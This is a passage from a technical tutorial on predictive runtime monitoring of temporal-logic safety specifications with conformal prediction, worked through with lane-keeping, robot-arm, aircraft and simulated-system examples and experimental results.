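The guarantee holds only if the disturbance stays within that limit. The CARLA study disturbs the steering with Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit. Engineers could choose a cut-off that the noise rarely exceeds, but the radii would then fail with some small probability, which the method does not quantify. The method also assumes linearity, which is an equally serious restriction because a car steered by a neural network from camera images does not respond linearly to its position in the lane. Set-membership methods for nonlinear systems replace linearity with another assumption, typically a known limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between nearby states.

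Worst-case radii also become wide over long horizons, because they allow for noise that pushes in the same direction at every step. Suppose $a$ is known to be exactly 1, so disturbances add up without dying out. After 20 steps, the worst-case radius is $20 \times 0.1 = 2$. If the noise is independent and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, it mostly cancels, and the state at step 20 lies within about 0.51 of its starting value in 95% of runs. A 95% conformal radius for that step would be close to 0.51 and would require no knowledge of the noise or the dynamics, but it would need a set of comparable recorded runs, and the state would fall outside it in about one run in twenty.

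## Turning state errors into a bound on robustness

The radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 limit how far the car can be from its predicted position at each of the next three steps. The monitor needs a lower bound on the robustness to decide whether the car will stay in its lane. The indirect method computes this bound as the lowest robustness possible if every true state lies within the radius around its predicted state.

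### From radii to a worst case

The procedure, which Lindemann and colleagues introduced in 2023, has five steps:

1. Rewrite the specification so that it contains no "not".
2. Place a ball around each predicted state $\hat{x}_\tau$. The ball $\mathcal{B}_\tau$ consists of all states whose distance from the prediction is at most the calibrated radius $r_\tau$.
3. For each predicate and each future step, find the smallest value of $h$ over the ball.
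4. For each step that the monitor has already observed, use the exact value $h(x_\tau)$.
5. Combine these values with the usual minimum and maximum rules.

The result is the worst-case robustness $\bar\rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}, \tau_0)$. It differs from ordinary robustness only in the score of a predicate $\mu$, written $\bar\rho^{\mu}(\hat{x}, \tau)$. Up to the current time $t$, this score is still the observed $h(x_\tau)$. At every later step it is

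$$\min_{\zeta \in \mathcal{B}_\tau} h(\zeta).$$

In the lane example, the state is a single number, so each ball is an interval. At step 3 of run A, the predicted cross-track error is 1.6 and the radius is 0.7, so the true value should lie between 0.9 and 2.3. The smallest $h$ in this interval is $2.25 - 2.3 = -0.05$. The other steps work the same way:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lower bound on robustness |
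|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, largest cross-track error in the interval | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | |
| Run A, smallest $h$ | 1.05 | 0.45 | −0.05 | **−0.05** |
| Run B, largest cross-track error in the interval | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | |
| Run B, smallest $h$ | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.95 | **0.25** |

The monitor certifies run B but not run A, although run A had the higher predicted robustness (0.65 against 0.45), because run A's closest approach to the line comes at the step where the predictor is least accurate. The car in run A could still stay in the lane despite the negative bound. The best estimate for step 3 is 1.6, well inside the line, and only the last 0.05 of the interval lies beyond it.

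If the radius were 0.7 at every step instead of varying by step, run B's bound would be $0.45 - 0.7 = -0.25$, and the monitor would certify neither run.

Observed states need no error radius. If the lane rule also covers the current step, and the car in run B has a cross-track error of 2.1 at that step, the step contributes exactly 0.15 and the bound for run B drops from 0.25 to 0.15. An observation can also settle a requirement early. If a car has to come within 1.25 of the centre at some point and has already been at 0.9, the score is at least 0.35 whatever the predictor returns. However, the method treats measurements as exact, so any sensor error carries over into the bound.

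### Finding the smallest value of a predicate

With one state variable and a simple $h$, checking the ends of the interval is enough. With more variables, the difficulty depends on the shape of $h$.

Consider a robot that must stay at least a distance $d$ from an obstacle at $o$, so that $h(x) = \|x - o\| - d$. This function is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Minimising it over a ball is therefore a convex optimisation problem, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard solvers find it efficiently.

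A rule to stay within a distance $d$ of a goal $g$ gives a concave function instead, $h(x) = d - \|x - g\|$, like $2.25 - |c|$ in the lane example, so minimising it is not a convex problem. Simple geometry still gives the minimum, because the worst state in the ball is the one farthest from the goal, where $h$ is lower than at the centre by exactly the radius. A more complicated non-convex $h$ may have no such formula, and a solver may stop at a local minimum above the global one. The bound would then be too high, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

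For such functions, Lindemann and colleagues use a shortcut that gives a value no higher than the true minimum. It requires a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how steeply $h$ can change:

$$|h(\zeta) - h(\zeta')| \leq L\,\|\zeta - \zeta'\| \quad \text{for all states } \zeta, \zeta'.$$

Within a radius $r_\tau$ of the prediction, $h$ can then fall by at most $L\,r_\tau$, so

$$\min_{\zeta \in \mathcal{B}_\tau} h(\zeta) \geq h(\hat{x}_\tau) - L\,r_\tau.$$

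The lane predicate has $L = 1$, and the shortcut gives the exact minimum. Multiplying $h$ by ten also raises $L$ to ten, so the margin and the robustness both grow tenfold and the verdict stays the same.

The shortcut loses precision when $h$ is steeper in some places than in others. The function $5.0625 - c^2$ describes the same lane as $2.25 - |c|$, since $2.25^2 = 5.0625$. Suppose the predicted cross-track error is 1.5 and the radius is 0.7. The largest possible error is 2.2, where $h$ is 0.22, so the car is safe throughout the interval. The steepest slope in the interval is 4.4, and the Lipschitz bound is $2.8125 - 4.4 \times 0.7 = -0.27$. The bound is negative because it applies the steepest slope across the whole radius, so the monitor can't certify a step that it could certify by exact minimisation.

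Underestimating $L$ is more dangerous because it makes the bound invalid. Lindemann and colleagues give a Lipschitz constant of one for the collision-avoidance function $\|\zeta_1 - \zeta_2\| - 0.5$. That is correct if $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are the positions of two objects and one of them is known. If the predictor forecasts both positions and the radius limits their combined Euclidean error, the constant has to be $\sqrt{2}$. With a radius of 1, each object can be 0.71 closer to the other than predicted, making the gap 1.41 smaller than predicted.

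### Why the bound holds

The proof applies to a run in which every true state lies inside its ball. The calibration in "Predicting several steps ahead and bounding the errors over the whole horizon" ensures that this happens with probability at least $1-\delta$.

In such a run, the true state at each future step lies in the ball, so the true value of each predicate is at least its smallest value over the ball. At observed steps, the two values are equal. The inequality $\rho^{\mu}(x, \tau) \geq \bar\rho^{\mu}(\hat{x}, \tau)$ therefore holds for every predicate at every relevant time.

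The rest follows by induction on the structure of the specification, because the inequality holds for a whole formula if it holds for the formula's parts. Let $a$ and $b$ be the true scores of two parts, and let $\bar{a} \leq a$ and $\bar{b} \leq b$ be their worst-case scores.

- For "and", the true score is the smaller of $a$ and $b$. Both are at least as large as the smaller of $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$, so $\min(a, b) \geq \min(\bar{a}, \bar{b})$.
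- For "or", the larger of $a$ and $b$ is at least as large as $\bar{a}$ and also at least as large as $\bar{b}$, so $\max(a, b) \geq \max(\bar{a}, \bar{b})$.

"Always" and "eventually" apply the same two arguments to a longer list of scores, and "until" combines them. Working upwards from the predicates, the inequality reaches the full specification:

$$P\big(\rho^{\phi}(x, \tau_0) \geq \bar\rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}, \tau_0)\big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

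The 2023 theorem covers only whether the specification is satisfied, which follows if the worst-case robustness is positive. The later survey by Lindemann and colleagues bounds the robustness value itself, as above, so a negative bound also indicates how bad a violation could be.

The only probabilistic part of this argument is the event that all states lie in their balls, and the rest is arithmetic. The robustness bound therefore has the same failure probability for a specification with fifty predicates as for one with a single predicate, and engineers can monitor several specifications with the same radii without dividing $\delta$ among them. The argument also doesn't depend on how engineers obtained the radii. With radii from set-membership identification, the bound holds in every run if the assumptions about the system and its noise are true.

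### Why "not" has to go first

The induction has no case for "not", because "not" turns a lower bound into an upper bound. If $a \geq \bar{a}$, then $-a \leq -\bar{a}$.

For example, suppose the requirement at step 3 of run A is that the car is *not* in its lane. Its true robustness is $-h$, and the smallest $h$ over the interval is −0.05. Flipping the sign gives +0.05, so the monitor would certify that the car will be outside its lane, even though the prediction puts it well inside. That 0.05 is the highest robustness the negated requirement could have. The lowest is $-h = -(2.25 - 0.9) = -1.35$, which occurs when the car is nearest the centre, at 0.9.

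Engineers therefore move each "not" inwards until it reaches a predicate. "Not (φ and ψ)" becomes "(not φ) or (not ψ)", and "not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ". The same rules hold after swapping "and" with "or" and "always" with "eventually". Two "nots" in a row cancel. A negated "until" takes more work, but over a bounded interval engineers can write it as a finite combination of "and" and "or".

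Once a "not" is directly in front of a predicate, they replace $h$ with $-h$. The monitor then minimises $-h$ over the ball, which gives the correct value of −1.35 in the example. The rewriting doesn't change the robustness of any trajectory, since $-\min(a, b)$ equals $\max(-a, -b)$. It can change the yes-or-no verdict only where $h$ is exactly zero, and a score of zero is inconclusive anyway.

Many specifications contain an implicit negation because "if A, then B" means "not A, or B". In the 2023 paper that introduced the normalised radii, Zhao and colleagues tested their monitors on a simulated robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector. If the box is less than 0.9 from the inspector, its speed must not exceed 0.6. To apply the indirect method, they rewrote this rule as "the distance is at least 0.9, or the speed is at most 0.6". The recovery rule for the CARLA car has the same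 form.

### A requirement that one good moment can meet

Under "always", a single uncertain step is enough to prevent certification. "Eventually" has the opposite effect. Suppose the car must come within 1.25 of the centre at some point in the next three steps, so that $h = 1.25 - |c|$ and the robustness is the largest of the three values. The predictions and radii are the same as before:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Robustness |
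|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, predicted $h$ | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| Run A, smallest $h$ | 0.05 | −0.55 | −1.05 | **0.05** |
| Run B, predicted $h$ | −0.55 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Run B, smallest $h$ | −0.75 | −0.15 | −0.05 | **−0.05** |

This time the monitor certifies run A but not run B. The car in run A is already near the centre at step 1, where the error radius is only 0.2, and later steps can't undo that success. The car in run B should get much closer to the centre, but not until steps 2 and 3, where the error radii are larger than the predicted margins.

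The bound for run B allows for a car that is at 1.4 at step 2 and 1.3 at step 3, missing the target both times. It doesn't account for the fact that the predictor would have to err outwards at both steps.

### Calibrating the predicates instead of the states

The balls extend equally in all directions, although errors in some directions are harmless. The full state of a lane-keeping car includes its angle to the lane as well as its cross-track error. If a prediction is off by 0.3 in cross-track error and by 0.4 in angle, the distance between the predicted and actual states is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. A radius built from such distances allows the cross-track error alone to be off by 0.5, which is more than the lane rule needs. The radius also grows when the car is closer to the centre of the lane than predicted, although the car is then safer than predicted.

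Zhao and colleagues avoid both problems in what they call Variant II, which measures errors in $h$ and not in the state. Let $h_1, \ldots, h_m$ be the functions of the specification's $m$ predicates. The score of calibration run $i$ is

$$R^{(i)} = \max_{j,\,\tau} \frac{h_j(\hat{x}_\tau^{(i)}) - h_j(x_\tau^{(i)})}{\alpha_{j,\tau}},$$

where the maximum covers all predicates $j$ and all predicted steps $\tau$. The constants $\alpha_{j,\tau}$ again come from separate runs, this time as the largest absolute error in $h_j$ at step $\tau$. With $C$ as the $p$-th smallest score, the monitor uses

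$$h_j(\hat{x}_\tau) - C\,\alpha_{j,\tau}$$

in place of the smallest value over a ball. All these lower bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is what the induction requires, so the rest of the proof stays the same.

The numerator can be positive or negative. If the model predicts a cross-track error of 1.6 and the actual value is 1.1, the state error is 0.5 but the numerator is $0.65 - 1.15 = -0.5$. The prediction was too pessimistic, so this step doesn't raise the score. If the actual value is 2.1, the numerator is +0.5 and the step counts in full.

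Suppose leaving out the harmless errors reduces $C$ in the lane example from 0.8 to 0.72, with the step constants unchanged. The margins become 0.18, 0.36 and 0.63. Run A's values are then 1.07, 0.49 and 0.02, so its bound of 0.02 is just enough to certify it. With the same constants, the switch can't increase $C$ here, because $h$ never changes by more than the state does. This isn't guaranteed for specifications with several predicates and separately chosen constants.

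The predicate-level version also needs less computation at runtime, because the monitor subtracts a fixed number instead of searching a ball of states. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to swarms of drones and compares the runtime computation of the two versions. The state-level version may need one optimisation for every combination of predicate, step and drone, and the difference in computation is largest when the predicates are non-convex. Calibration takes longer at the predicate level, since engineers must evaluate every predicate on every calibration run, but they do this before deployment.

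To keep the computation for those searches manageable in the state-level version of the robot-arm experiment, Zhao and colleagues reduced each recording from 917 time steps to 25 and predicted the last 13. This reduction also matters for safety, because a monitor that evaluates about one step in 37 cannot detect a brief breach between two samples.

However, predicate-level calibration ties the error bounds to particular predicates, whereas state-level radii work for any requirement on the same states. A new predicate requires new scores, which engineers can compute from the old recordings without retraining the predictor. Changing only a threshold requires no new scores, because the constant cancels in the numerator. For example, the error in $2.0 - |c|$ is the same as the error in $2.25 - |c|$.

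### Worst cases that cannot occur together

Both versions find a worst case for each predicate separately, then combine the results. Ideally, the monitor would minimise the robustness of the whole specification over all trajectories that stay within the balls. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues describes this joint minimum as hard to compute, so the method uses the step-by-step calculation as a lower bound.

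For specifications built only from "and" and "always", the two values are equal, because the order of taking minimums doesn't affect the result. The bounds of −0.05 and 0.25 for the lane rule are therefore the exact worst cases over the intervals. The two values can differ when a specification offers alternatives, since the worst state for one alternative may not be the worst for the other.

In the robot arm example, suppose the predicted distance from the inspector is 1.0 and the predicted speed is 0.5, so each condition in the rule holds with a margin of 0.1. The state combines position and speed, and its radius is 0.13. An error of 0.13 in position alone reduces the first margin to −0.03, and an error of 0.13 in speed alone does the same to the second. The larger of the two values is −0.03, so the monitor doesn't certify the rule.

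Yet no state in the ball breaks the rule. To break it, the box would have to be more than 0.1 closer *and* more than 0.1 faster than predicted, a combined error of more than 0.141. In the worst state in the ball, the box is 0.092 closer and 0.092 faster than predicted, which leaves a robustness of about 0.008. Engineers can get this value by treating "far enough or slow enough" as a single predicate whose function is the larger of the two margins. Here that function is still convex, so its smallest value over the ball is easy to find. But the monitor then no longer reports separate bounds for distance and speed.

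The balls also leave out how a system moves from one step to the next. Suppose a rule is met if the car is to the left of one line at step 2 or to the right of another at step 3. The worst case puts the car 0.4 to the right of its predicted position at step 2 and 0.7 to the left of it at step 3. The car would have to move 1.1 further left between those steps than the model predicted, which the radii allow but a real car may be unable to do.

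Finally, the proof requires every radius to hold, but a robustness bound can still hold when one fails. If the car in run B is off by 0.8 at step 3, it is outside its interval but still only 1.4 from the centre, where $h$ is 0.85, far above the bound of 0.25. Coverage therefore tends to exceed $1-\delta$, and "Choosing between the direct and the indirect method" reports by how much.

### Which condition may fail, and when

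The indirect method computes a lower bound for every predicate at every step before it computes the final bound. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues defines a monitor as interpretable if it provides such bounds for all predicates and times, and the bounds all hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The paper illustrates the benefit with two known signals. From each of six starting times, both signals must be non-negative at the same moment at least once within the next three steps. The robustness of −1 shows that this requirement is violated, but not why. The individual predicate values show that the first signal is negative at times 0, 1, 2 and 3, which alone explains the violation because the window that starts at time 0 contains no acceptable moment.

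With predictions, a negative entry marks a *possible* failure, and whether it matters depends on the formula. In the "eventually" example, run A has negative entries at steps 2 and 3, but these are harmless because the entry at step 1 is positive. To trace a negative bound to its source, the operator starts from the whole specification and works down. Under "and" or "always", every negative part is a potential problem. Under "or" or "eventually", all the alternatives are negative, and repairing one of them is enough.

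An aircraft requirement from the survey shows how this can guide a response. The plane must always stay at or above 100 feet, and its speed must not exceed 650 feet per second whenever it is below 300 feet. Without the "if", the second part reads "altitude at least 300, or speed at most 650". Suppose that, at one future step, the lowest altitude in the ball is 240 feet and the highest speed is 670 feet per second:

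| Condition | Lower bound on $h$ |
|---|---|
| Altitude at least 100 feet | 140 |
| Altitude at least 300 feet | −60 |
| Speed at most 650 feet per second | −20 |

The "or" evaluates to −20, and so does the whole requirement at this step. The crew could not tell from the total alone whether the plane might hit the ground or merely fly too fast at low altitude. The entries rule out hitting the ground at this step and show that the crew could fix the problem by either slowing down or staying above 300 feet. The crew can't tell which is easier by comparing the numbers, because one is in feet and the other in feet per second.

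To show that a violation is likely, the monitor can apply the same procedure to the negated specification, rewritten without "not". In the lane example, it would certify a violation at a single step only if the whole interval lay beyond the line. At step 3, where the radius is 0.7, the predicted cross-track error would have to exceed 2.95. The same state-level balls work for both checks because they bound $h$ from above and below. The predicate-level scores bound it only from below, so the check for violations needs its own calibration.

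Run A is far from a certified violation, but the operator can still use its entries to see how much time is left. The bounds are 1.05 at step 1, 0.45 at step 2 and −0.05 at step 3, so as long as the radii hold, the car could cross the line at step 3 but not earlier. If the fallback controller takes two steps to gain control, the operator has to start it now.

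## Bounding the error of the predicted robustness itself

The direct method bounds the error of the predicted robustness itself. Engineers compare the predicted robustness of each recorded run with its true robustness, then use conformal prediction to compute a single margin from the differences. The indirect method instead bounds the error of every predicted state and then calculates how far those errors could lower the robustness. Lindemann and colleagues introduced both methods in a 2023 paper.

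### One score per run

The engineers first fix the specification, the time $t$ of the check and the failure probability $\delta$. The procedure then has five steps:

1. For each calibration run, give the predictor the states up to time $t$ and compute the predicted robustness $\hat{\rho}^{(i)}$ from the observed and predicted states.
2. Compute the true robustness $\rho^{(i)}$ from the complete recording.
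3. Subtract the true value from the predicted one. The difference is the run's score:
$$R^{(i)} = \hat{\rho}^{(i)} - \rho^{(i)}.$$
4. Sort the $K$ scores and let $C$ be the $p$-th smallest, with $p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$.
5. At runtime, compute the predicted robustness of the present run and subtract $C$.

The first four steps take place before deployment. At runtime the monitor needs only a forecast, one evaluation of the robustness rules and one subtraction.

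Three calibration runs from the lane example show what the score measures:

| Predicted cross-track errors | Actual cross-track errors | Predicted robustness | True robustness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.3, 1.5 | 1.1, 1.5, 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 1.7, 1.2, 0.9 | 1.6, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.6, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

In the last run, the forecast for step 3 is off by 0.7. The score is still zero because the car is closest to the line at step 1, where the forecast is exact. The indirect method would count this run's error as large, since 0.7 is the full radius at step 3.

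With 200 calibration runs and $\delta = 0.05$, $C$ is again the 191st smallest score. Suppose it is 0.5. The bounds for the two runs under way are then:

| | Predicted robustness | Direct bound | Indirect bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.65 | **0.15** | **−0.05** |
| Run B | 0.45 | **−0.05** | **0.25** |

The direct method certifies run A and the indirect method certifies run B. They differ because the direct method subtracts the same $C$ from the predicted robustness of every run, whichever step is critical. Run A is closest to the line at step 3, where predictions are poor, but the method subtracts only 0.5. It subtracts the same amount for run B, even though that run is closest at step 1, where predictions are accurate. The results don't contradict each other, because a negative lower bound does not mean that the car will leave the lane.

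### Why only optimism counts

The score is signed because a lower bound on robustness only has to account for predictions that were too optimistic. These give positive scores and can hide a violation. A negative score means that the run was more robust than predicted.

Using the absolute difference would also give a valid bound, but a looser one. If the errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the 95% quantile of the signed errors would be 1.64 standard deviations and that of the absolute errors 1.96. The margin would be 19% larger only to cover cases where the actual robustness is higher than predicted.

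The signed score also corrects a bias that exists even when the state forecasts are right on average. Suppose the predicted cross-track error is 1.0 at each of three steps, and the true value at each step is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, independently of the others. The predicted robustness is 1.25. The true robustness is 1.45 if all three values are 0.8, which has probability 1/8, and 1.05 otherwise. The average true robustness is therefore 1.10, so the prediction is 0.15 too high on average. This happens because "always" takes the robustness of the worst step, and with three uncertain steps, at least one will probably be worse than forecast.

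"Eventually" has the opposite bias because it takes the best step. Calibration accounts for either bias, even when its direction is unknown. If a predictor is pessimistic in nearly all calibration runs, $C$ can be negative, which puts the lower bound above the predicted robustness.

The same $C$ gives no upper bound on the true robustness, which engineers need to certify that a violation is coming. They can get one by reversing the sign of the score, to true minus predicted, and computing a separate quantile from the same recordings. If the upper and lower bounds must hold together with failure probability $\delta$, the two calibrations have to split $\delta$ between them, for example with half each.

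### The bound and its proof

The guarantee is Theorem 1 of Lindemann and colleagues, and the proof takes only a few lines. With the predictor, the specification and the time of the check all fixed, the scores are exchangeable if the runs are, and split conformal prediction gives $P(R^{(0)} \leq C) \geq 1-\delta$. Writing out the score of the present run,

$$P\big(\rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}, \tau_0) - \rho^{\phi}(x, \tau_0) \leq C\big) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

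and moving the terms around,

$$P\big(\rho^{\phi}(x, \tau_0) \geq \rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}, \tau_0) - C\big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

The monitor certifies a run when $\rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}, \tau_0) > C$, that is, when the lower bound is above zero. If a certified run breaks the specification, its true robustness is zero or less and therefore below the bound. This can happen only when the bound fails, so the probability that a run is certified *and* breaks the specification is at most $\delta$. This does not mean that 95% of certified runs are safe, for reasons given in "Reading the guarantee correctly".

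The proof does not depend on the structure of the specification, so negations don't have to be rewritten. The method also needs no worst-case search and no Lipschitz constant, which could be wrong. The proof does not depend on the horizon either, so a longer horizon does not raise the minimum number of calibration runs. But the operator gets only a single number. For run B, the operator can't tell from the direct bound of −0.05 which step or condition is responsible. The operator can inspect the forecast, but its individual values have no calibrated margins.

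Instead of fixing $\delta$, engineers can find the smallest $\delta$ at which a run would still pass. Lindemann and colleagues suggest approximating it by trying a grid of values. For example, if 196 of the 200 calibration scores are below run A's predicted robustness of 0.65, the run would pass for any $\delta$ down to $5/201 \approx 0.025$. This value is convenient for comparing runs, but the theorem assumes a $\delta$ chosen in advance, and 2.5% is not the probability that this particular car will leave its lane.

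### When the specification changes

A new specification changes the predicted and true robustness of every calibration run, so the old $C$ no longer applies. The engineers can keep the trajectory predictor, because it forecasts only states. If they also kept their 200 recordings and the matching forecasts, they can evaluate the new specification on both, sort the 200 differences and read off the new $C$. They need a new predictor only if the specification covers a longer horizon than the current predictor can forecast, or depends on a quantity it does not forecast.

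Moving the lane limit doesn't change $C$, because the threshold cancels in the difference, as it does in predicate-level calibration. When a rule has several conditions, however, moving a threshold can change $C$. For example, a robot may have to keep both its distance and a low speed. At one step, the predicted margins are 0.5 for distance and 0.3 for speed, while the actual margins are 0.1 and 0.3. Robustness is the smaller margin, so the score is $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. If the speed limit drops by 0.3, both speed margins become zero and determine the predicted and actual robustness, so the score falls to zero.

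Each specification also has its own $C$, and each bound has its own chance of failing. Engineers who want five direct bounds to hold in the same run must divide $\delta$ among them or calibrate the largest of the five errors as one score. The indirect method's state-level radii avoid this. A direct $C$ is also tied to one checking time $t$, which matters in "Running the monitor throughout an operation".

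### Two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator

Lindemann and colleagues tested the direct method in 2022–23 on two of the neural-network controllers from the earlier CARLA study. One had learned to drive by imitating an expert. The other used a control barrier function, a function of the state that stays above zero as long as the car is safe. Its designers had learned this function from expert demonstrations, and the controller steers to keep it from going negative.

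The car had to follow its lane through a long left turn of 180 degrees. It started up to 1 unit from the centre of the lane, at an angle of up to 0.4, and Gaussian noise disturbed its controls. Each controller had 200 calibration drives and 100 test drives, and $\delta$ was 0.05. The monitor checked the imitation controller at time step 273 and the barrier controller at step 190. These steps are at roughly the same place in the turn, but their numbers differ because the two sets of recordings had different sampling times.

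The monitor checked the two rules introduced earlier, which both apply after the first 10 seconds of driving. The safety rule limits the cross-track error to 2.25. If the error reaches 1.25, the recovery rule requires the car to begin, within five seconds, a five-second stretch with the error at or below 1.25.

Both specifications start at time zero ($\tau_0 = 0$), so the monitor has observed part of what they cover by the time of the check, which can make prediction easier. If neither the forecast nor the rest of the drive brings a car closer to the line than it came before the check, the predicted and true robustness under the safety rule are equal and the score is zero.

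The same predictors served for both rules, with a separate $C$ for each combination of rule and controller:

| Controller | Rule | Test runs in which the bound held | Certified runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Safety | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Barrier function | Safety | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Imitation | Recovery | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Barrier function | Recovery | 92 of 100 | 2 |

Three of the four coverage figures are at or above the 95% target. The fourth is 92 out of 100, and the section "Reading the guarantee correctly" discusses whether it contradicts the theorem.

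Lindemann and colleagues report the last column the other way round, as the 98 to 100 runs in which "certified" implied "rule met". That implication also counts as true for every run that the monitor did not certify, so a monitor that never certified anything would score 100. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how useful the certificates were.

For the safety rule, $C$ was smaller with the barrier controller, possibly because that car's cross-track error varied less and was therefore easier to predict. For the recovery rule, $C$ was fairly small with both controllers, but this does not help much because the robustness itself was also small.

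### A wider margin for harder cases

A constant $C$ gives the same margin to a car cruising down the middle of a straight lane and to one entering a bend on a wet road. That margin is wider than the first case needs and may be too narrow for the second. The 95% level can still hold on average over the two.

Zhao and colleagues describe a remedy that needs a second predictor, $\omega$. It takes the observed states and estimates how large the error $|R|$ will be. Each calibration score is then divided by this estimate:

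$$\tilde{R}^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)}}{\omega(x_0^{(i)}, \ldots, x_t^{(i)})}.$$

If $\tilde{C}$ is the $p$-th smallest of these ratios, the lower bound for the present run becomes

$$\rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}, \tau_0) - \tilde{C}\,\omega(x_0, \ldots, x_t).$$

The proof is the same as before, because dividing by a positive number and then multiplying by it preserves the inequality. Engineers have to train $\omega$ on runs outside the calibration set, for the same reason that the step constants $\alpha_\tau$ must come from separate runs. Those constants vary only between steps, whereas $\omega$ varies between runs. Engineers can also scale the indirect method's scores this way.

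Suppose $\tilde{C} = 2$ in the lane example, and $\omega$ is 0.3 for run A, which is drifting outwards, and 0.15 for run B, which is returning to the centre. The margins are 0.6 and 0.3, and the bounds are 0.05 and 0.15. The monitor now certifies both runs, whereas with the constant margin of 0.5 it certified only run A. However, any run with $\omega$ above 0.25 gets a wider margin than before.

The guarantee holds even if $\omega$ predicts the errors poorly. But if $\omega$ has little to do with the actual errors, dividing by it makes the scores vary more, and the margins can be wider than the constant one. Even with scaling, the guarantee holds only on average across situations. If $\omega$ regularly underestimates the errors on wet bends, the bound will fail there more than 5% of the time.

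### Predicting robustness without predicting the trajectory

If the monitor needs only the robustness, a network can learn to predict it directly from the current state. Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022) trained such a network in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*. Because the system is random, the same state can lead to many futures, each with its own robustness, so the network estimates the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of these values rather than a single best guess.

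The training data were made by sampling states, simulating 50 futures from each and computing the robustness of every future. The network learned to predict quantiles of the robustness by minimizing the pinball loss, which penalizes overprediction and underprediction at different rates. For the 5% quantile, the loss is 0.05 for each unit by which the true value exceeds the prediction and 0.95 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the prediction slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.05 per unit for each outcome above it and increases the loss by 0.95 per unit for each outcome below it. These changes balance when 5% of outcomes lie below the prediction.

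These learned quantiles can be wrong, so a calibration step called conformalised quantile regression corrects them. If the network predicts a lower quantile $q_{\text{lo}}$ and an upper quantile $q_{\text{hi}}$, and the true robustness is $\rho$, the score is

$$R = \max\big(q_{\text{lo}} - \rho,\; \rho - q_{\text{hi}}\big).$$

The score is positive if $\rho$ lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. With $C$ as the usual quantile of the scores, the corrected interval runs from $q_{\text{lo}} - C$ to $q_{\text{hi}} + C$. When the network's intervals are too wide, $C$ is negative and the correction narrows them. For example, predicted quantiles of 0.10 and 1.20 and a true robustness of 0.02 give a score of 0.08. If $C$ is 0.06, the corrected interval runs from 0.04 to 1.26, which is entirely above zero, so the monitor classifies the state as safe. An interval entirely below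 zero means the state is unsafe, and one that contains zero means the result is inconclusive.

The interval's width adapts to the state here without a separate $\omega$, because the two predicted quantiles are farther apart where the future is less certain. A monitor that uses only a lower bound could calibrate $q_{\text{lo}} - \rho$ alone, which is the direct score with a predicted quantile in place of the predicted robustness.

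Cairoli and colleagues tried the method on four simulated systems: automatic delivery of an anaesthetic, a heated tank with pumps that can fail, a building with two to eight heated rooms, and a network of two to six genes that suppress one another. The target coverage was 90%. The last column of this selection from their results is the width of the range that held the central 90% of the simulated robustness values, a yardstick for how narrow an interval can reasonably be:

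| System and rule | Coverage | Average interval width | Width of the simulated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia, stay in the safe range for an hour | 88.0% | 0.135 | 0.050 |
| Anaesthesia, one variable eventually drops below another | 91.3% | 0.450 | 0.194 |
| Two rooms, temperature of room 1 | 90.2% | 0.331 | 0.317 |
| Two rooms, temperature of room 2 | 91.6% | 0.259 | 0.164 |
| Two genes, protein of gene 1 | 89.9% | 0.874 | 0.800 |
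| Two genes, protein of gene 2 | 89.6% | 0.578 | 0.423 |

Across all the experiments, the intervals were on average 34% wider than the simulated range. The excess ranged from 0.3% to 170% and was largest for the first anaesthesia rule. At most about 4% of the verdicts were wrong. The share of open verdicts was usually below 10%, but it reached about 30% in some cases where the simulated range ended very close to zero, which made "open" a reasonable answer.

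The network takes microseconds at runtime because the slow computation happens beforehand. Generating the data took around 20 hours for the larger models. Each new specification also requires new training, since the network learns the robustness of only one specification, whereas the trajectory-based method needs only a new $C$.

To soften this drawback, Cairoli and colleagues combine existing monitors when a new rule joins two old ones with "and" or "or". One of their two methods takes the union of the two intervals. The union does not always keep the coverage of the originals, although they state that it does. For example, if both intervals run from 0 to 1, the first robustness is −1 in 10% of futures, and the second is −1 in a different 10%, then each interval has 90% coverage. The robustness of the rule formed with "and" is the smaller of the two values, which is −1 in 20% of futures,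 so the union covers only 80%. Error radii that each hold at one step but not over the whole horizon have the same problem. This worst case did not arise in the experiments, where the union covered about 90% to 94%.

The other method does not have this gap. For "and", it takes the smaller of the two lower quantiles and the smaller of the two upper quantiles, then calibrates the result on runs scored for the combined rule, without retraining the networks. These intervals were on average 10% wider than the simulated range, compared with 19% for the union and 12.5% for a network trained for the combined rule. Neither method can build an "always" or an "eventually" from existing monitors.

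All these coverage figures come from independently sampled test states. When Cairoli and colleagues applied the monitor to 20 successive states of one run, its intervals were sometimes slightly too narrow or too wide, because successive states are not exchangeable with the calibration states.

### Several distinct futures

A single interval is a poor summary when the future can take distinct courses. A car approaching a crossroads may turn left, go straight on or turn right into a one-way street. The first two courses are legal and the third is not, so the robustness values form clusters on either side of zero. An interval that covers 90% of the values has to include the gap between the clusters, which contains zero, so the verdict is always "open".

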